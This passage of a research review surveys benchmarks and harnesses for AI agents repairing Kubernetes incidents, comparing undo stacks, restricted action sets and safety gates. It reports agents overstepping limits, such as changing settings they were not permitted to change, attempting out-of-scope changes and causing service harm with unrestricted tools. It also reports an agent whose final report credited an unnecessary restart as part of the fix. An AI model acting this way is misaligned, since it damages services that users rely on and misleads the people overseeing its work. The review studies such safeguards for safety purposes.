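The stack is an inverse log, so it restores only the objects the agent changed. Kubernetes makes this fairly easy, because the undo agent only has to put the earlier target state back.

The harness refuses commands that it can't undo, such as deleting a namespace, which holds a whole group of services. It makes others reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup disk when the agent asks to delete it. It also blocks commands that wait for a person to type something. Without that block, 10.5% of the commands from GPT-4o would have hung.

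### The no-regression rule

Chen and colleagues score how bad a state s is with

µ(s) = w₁ × |A| + w₂ × |V| + w₃ × |L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service guarantees (such as a promised response time), and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w are positive, and µ is infinite if the whole system is down. A plan that takes the system from s_pre to s_post commits only if µ(s_post) is finite and µ(s_post) ≤ µ(s_pre). Otherwise the undo agent restores s_pre.

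If b is the score when the detection agent first noticed the failure, the rule, called transactional no-regression, is

µ(s) ≤ b for every state s visible outside a transaction.

The proof is by induction. The starting state has score b. Reading changes nothing, a commit can't raise the score, and an undo returns to a state that already satisfied the rule.

The proof assumes that nobody else changes the system during the plan and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. A third assumption, a limit of 20 commands per plan, keeps each plan short but isn't needed for the proof.

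"Visible" here means visible to the other agents. Chen and colleagues illustrate the score with two upgrades of a service, one using a faulty version of the program and one using a working version. If an agent tried them in that order, the scores would be:

| | Faulty version | Working version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 15 | 15 |
| Partway through | 24 | 22 |
| After the last command | 30 | 11 |
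| Decision | Undo | Commit |
| Score the other agents see | 15 | 11 |

Customers would also experience the 22, the 24 and the 30. By this measure, the service was twice as bad at the end of the failed attempt as before the agent acted, and this could happen many times over nine retries. The rule limits the state in which an attempt can leave the system, but not how bad the service gets during the attempt.

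The score also covers only damage that shows up as an alert, a broken guarantee or an unhealthy machine. Deleting old backups would leave µ unchanged, so the plan would commit. Only the command filter could prevent the deletion.

### An incident that took two attempts

One test incident shows how retry and undo work together. A faulty redeployment of a hotel-booking application removed its storage classes, the definitions Kubernetes uses to create disks. The databases couldn't start, and all 117 test requests failed.

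The agent eventually noticed that one database was waiting for a storage class called "geo-storage". It created the class using Amazon's disk service, which didn't work on that cluster. The health checks found 12 remaining problems, so the undo agent took the only entry off the stack and deleted the new storage class. On the second attempt, the agent listed the existing storage classes, saw which disk service they used, and created all six missing ones correctly. After a five-minute wait, all 117 test requests succeeded. Solving the problem took about 14 minutes and $6.70 in model costs.

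The undo mattered because Kubernetes doesn't allow changes to the disk service of an existing storage class. With the wrong "geo-storage" still in place, applying the correct version would have produced an error. A careful agent could have deleted the wrong one on its own, but this agent would first have had to work out that the class it had left behind was causing the error.

The formal rule would probably have kept the wrong storage class, because adding it didn't make the service worse. STRATUS undid it anyway because the service was still broken. In practice, STRATUS undoes every attempt that fails to repair the service, which is a stricter rule than the one Chen and colleagues use in their proofs.

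The notes from the first attempt helped less. A rollback restores the system, but it can leave a wrong diagnosis in the notes. Here the diagnosis was a connection problem with Consul, the program the application's services use to find one another, so the agent began its second attempt by restarting Consul unnecessarily. Its final report still listed the restart as part of the fix.

### How much undo added

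Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the repair problems of two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, and then removed its parts one at a time. These are the numbers of problems it solved with GPT-4o:

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 9 |
| Retries with undo | 9 | 9 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying was nearly useless without undo, apparently because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. The best competing agent solved six problems. On ITBench, undo did not help. In eight of its problems, the injected fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs), so there was little to undo. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting pods would not fix lasting faults such as a wrong setting.

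The evidence for undo is therefore six extra problems solved on one small benchmark with one old model. The results also depend heavily on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. When only the temperature changed, STRATUS's success rate on the same 13 problems ranged from 33% to 69%.

### Misleading signals

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) was a broader test, with 90 problems on live Kubernetes clusters, each run three times per agent. An agent had to name the cause and then repair the service. In half of the experiment, the researchers also injected noise, meaning short, harmless disturbances such as an unrelated program restarting.

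| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis, without noise | With noise | Successful repair, without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |

Diagnosis succeeded in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs and repair in 40.4% to 78.5%. Noise lowered the diagnosis rate for every agent because they all tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found. It affected repair less in three of the four cases. An agent can repair a service without understanding the fault because a standard remedy fits the symptom, or because it notices that the problem persists and tries something else. After a wrong diagnosis, repair succeeded in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and the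 noise.

Clark and colleagues credit the best repair rate, 78.5%, to STRATUS's undo-and-retry. They may be right, but they didn't run STRATUS without undo, and several of them also built STRATUS. Claude Code with the same model was only 2.9 points behind, or about eight runs out of 270. With noise, STRATUS's repair rate fell by 17.4 points, while Claude Code's didn't fall. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that undo depends on health checks, so a temporary disturbance can make a correct repair look like a failure and cause STRATUS to undo it.

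Some faults were too hard for nearly all the agents. In one problem, services waited only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retried up to 30 times, so a brief shortage of computing power set off a metastable failure. Agents usually found the bad retry settings, but none identified both those settings and the resource limit that kept the failure going. STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed and repaired 17.9% of the 13 problems with unfamiliar kinds of failure, compared with 63.7% of the problems taken from older benchmarks.

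### Seven permitted actions

STRATUS accepts most commands and reverses the bad ones, but *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) limits the agent to seven actions: restart a service, drain traffic from it, restore the traffic, cut off a failing dependency, limit the rate of requests, change the number of copies, and return to the previous configuration. Each action comes with a way to repeat, reverse or compensate for it. A small trusted program checks every plan, returns the reason if it rejects one, and allows three attempts at a valid plan. It also keeps a journal on disk, so after a crash it can finish or reverse a half-done repair.

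A program uses observability data to limit the agent's blast radius. It reads recent traces to find which services depend on the broken one, and the agent may act only on that group. In traces from the Chinese company Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of eight services and at most 177. The method needs fairly complete traces, because when a system keeps only half of them, 46% of the connections between services remain visible and the group may be too small.

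Bindschaedler counts an action as harmful if it makes the service more than 10% worse on its targets for more than 30 seconds, compared with the average over the minute before the agent first acted. The targets are to answer 99% of requests within 100 milliseconds and to keep errors below 0.1%. The first five seconds after an action don't count, since restarts always cause a brief disturbance.

| Agent's tools | Harm in simulation | Harm in online tests (social network application) |
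|---|---|---|
| Any command | 77% of 100 incidents | 90% of 30 |
| The seven actions | 24% of 100 | 0% of 30 |
| The seven actions, with a second model reviewing plans | 4% of 100 | 0% of 50 |

The simulation estimates harm from a model of how damage spreads, which Bindschaedler adjusted to fit the agents' behavior. The online tests use real faults in a running application, and the gap between 90% and 0% is too large to be due to chance. These tests are not evidence that the reviewer helps, because agents with restricted tools caused no harm even without it. With 30 incidents, zero harm is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. All the agents used GPT-4, and a current model with unrestricted tools would probably cause harm in fewer than 90% of incidents.

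An agent that did nothing would also score zero harm, and Kubernetes would still restart failed programs by itself. For services behind the front end, Kubernetes needed about 10 seconds, while the agent took 23. For services that customers reach directly, the agent saved less than two seconds out of 75.

A short list of actions also limits what an agent can repair. The hotel application needed new storage classes, and probably none of the seven actions could have created them. A company can add actions to the list, but somebody has to foresee the need.

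### Knowing when a repair is finished

Newer benchmarks check more than whether the alarm has stopped. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 repair tasks, built by planting one or more faults in three business applications: a chat service, an online shop and a system for company records. A repair must pass both an outcome gate and a safety gate. The outcome gate measures speed and errors under fresh traffic. The safety gate restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only permitted settings.

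The evaluation covered 3,000 trials with ten models in ordinary coding harnesses. Averaged over reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of trials, Claude Opus 5.5 54%, Claude Fable 5.1 44%, GPT-6 Sol 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol 37%, Claude Opus 5 36%, GLM-5.3 31%, GPT-5.6 Terra 28%, and Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 26% each. The best combination of model and reasoning setting passed about 64%. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, going from the lowest to the highest raised the pass rate by only 4.6 points and more than doubled the cost.

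In 1,638 trials the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those trials still failed. In 340 of the failures, the only problem was that the service hadn't recovered, often because a backlog was still draining or duplicate records left by the fault remained. In another 329, the agent failed a safety check, mostly by spoiling its own repair. For example, some agents corrected the number of database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

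Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. This doesn't show that waiting is harmful, because slower agents often kept changing things and harder cases take longer, although the pattern also held within 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data. A harness could separate waiting from making changes by blocking further changes once its checks pass, then watching the service under traffic for a few minutes. It could also save the repaired state as a checkpoint, so that an agent that spoils its repair returns to the working version instead of the original fault. Fu and colleagues didn't test either idea.

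In 448 of the failed trials, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't permit it to change. The checks were hidden, so some agents may not have known about limits that an intent record would have listed.

### Sixty faults in one shift

Real incidents overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) inject about 60 faults into an application over an hour, with up to 11 active at a time, and then watch for another 30 minutes. Every two minutes they start a fresh run of the agent, which lasts at most 110 seconds. Each run gets the full history of alerts, but the agent remembers its earlier work only through notes it keeps in a private workspace. They test nine agent designs, each with Kimi K2.5 and with GPT-5.6 Luna, and a rule-based program that uses no model.

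The best design scored 41.3 out of 100, almost entirely for grouping alerts and locating faults. No design repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, and the rule-based program did as well as any agent. The test is harsh, since the benchmark removes each fault after only four to twelve minutes, and both models are modest. In one case, Claude Code identified the right service but tried two useless settings and a rejected patch before it reached the correct rollback, two minutes before the fault ended anyway.

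Tian and colleagues also measure how often agents overreach:

Risk = (O + F) / (N + F)

N is the number of changes an agent made, O is the number of those changes that fell outside the part of the system affected by the incident, and F is the number of times it attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading a protected secret. If an agent makes ten changes, two of them out of scope, and attempts one forbidden operation, its risk is (2 + 1)/(10 + 1) = 0.273. No agent attempted a forbidden operation in the real runs, and the highest risk was 0.349.

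A low risk didn't mean that users were better off. Tian and colleagues compared the number of failed or slow requests under each design with the number when nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, one design had a risk of 0.015 but caused 50% more bad requests than doing nothing, while another had a risk of 0.217 and reduced them by 13%. The risk formula gives every change the same weight, and a change inside the affected area can still be the wrong one. Five of the nine designs made things worse for users when run with Kimi K2.5, and one did with GPT-5.6 Luna.

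### Effects that no study has isolated

The two repair systems use all four safeguards in some form, while the two autumn benchmarks mostly supply tools and limits and leave the rest to the agent.

| | Reversible actions | Bounded retries | Observability | Lasting intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | Stack of earlier states, no commands without an undo | 20 commands per plan, nine retries | Alerts, test requests and health checks decide what stays | Notes on failed attempts, limits in the command filter |
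| Bindschaedler's design | An inverse or compensation for every action | Three attempts at a valid plan | Traces decide which services the agent may touch | Journal of repairs, limits in the list of actions |
| Incident-Arena | No general undo | One hour | Read-only metrics and logs | Task instructions, hidden limits |
| SRE-Marathon | A rollback tool | 110 seconds per start, capped actions | Alerts, metrics, logs and traces | Private workspace |

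Only Chen and colleagues tested undo directly, in two comparisons that found a gain on AIOpsLab and none on ITBench. Bindschaedler's comparison shows a clearer gain with restricted actions, but the same program also enforces scope and reverses failed plans, so the effects of the three can't be separated. Chen and colleagues also varied the number of steps an agent could take and found little gain beyond 15, but they measured success, not damage, and kept the retry limit at nine. SREGym varied the quality of the signals but not the agent's tools for reading them.

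The closest thing to a test of lasting records is a comparison of two designs in SRE-Marathon. Both make one model call per start, with the same prompt, and keep a list of incidents. In one, the model decides which alerts belong to which incident, while in the other a rule-based program decides and the model can't move an alert the program has placed. The design with the program scored 41.3 against 23.5 with Kimi K2.5, and 31.3 against 8.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna. This supports letting the harness write the factual parts of a record, although the gain came almost entirely in diagnosis.

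Nobody has switched the four safeguards on and off in one system to see how they interact. Testing all 16 combinations on SREGym's 90 problems, with three runs each, would take 4,320 runs per model. Clark and colleagues made 2,160 runs in total, so the experiment is feasible. It could show, for example, whether undo helps or hurts when the signals are noisy.

### What a test cluster leaves out

In all these tests, a program generates the customer requests. Bindschaedler's application received about 30 requests a second, and a failed one affected only the measurements. On a live system, a failed request may mean that a guest books elsewhere or pays twice. When STRATUS undoes a plan, it doesn't undo what happened to customers while the plan was running.

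Researchers can also discard a test cluster after each run, so lost data doesn't affect the results unless they check for it. Incident-Arena checks for it, and many of its failures involved duplicate or inconsistent records. STRATUS's severity score has no term for lost data. If a plan restored an old copy of a bookings table, the service's speed and error rate could look perfect while a day's bookings were missing.

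Outside parties and human engineers are also absent. Chen and colleagues concede that effects on external systems are hard to undo, and Bindschaedler treats payments and messages to users as irreversible, so the agent needs a person's approval for them. STRATUS's lock stops its own agents from working at the same time, but it doesn't stop a human engineer from working on the same service, and an undo could erase the engineer's repair.

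*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of published research, lists four repair agents that companies already use on live systems. One assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find the cause by 25.8%. Another had a 7.1% rate of errors that it caused itself, after more than a year in use. All of these reports come from the companies that built the agents, and nobody has replicated them independently.
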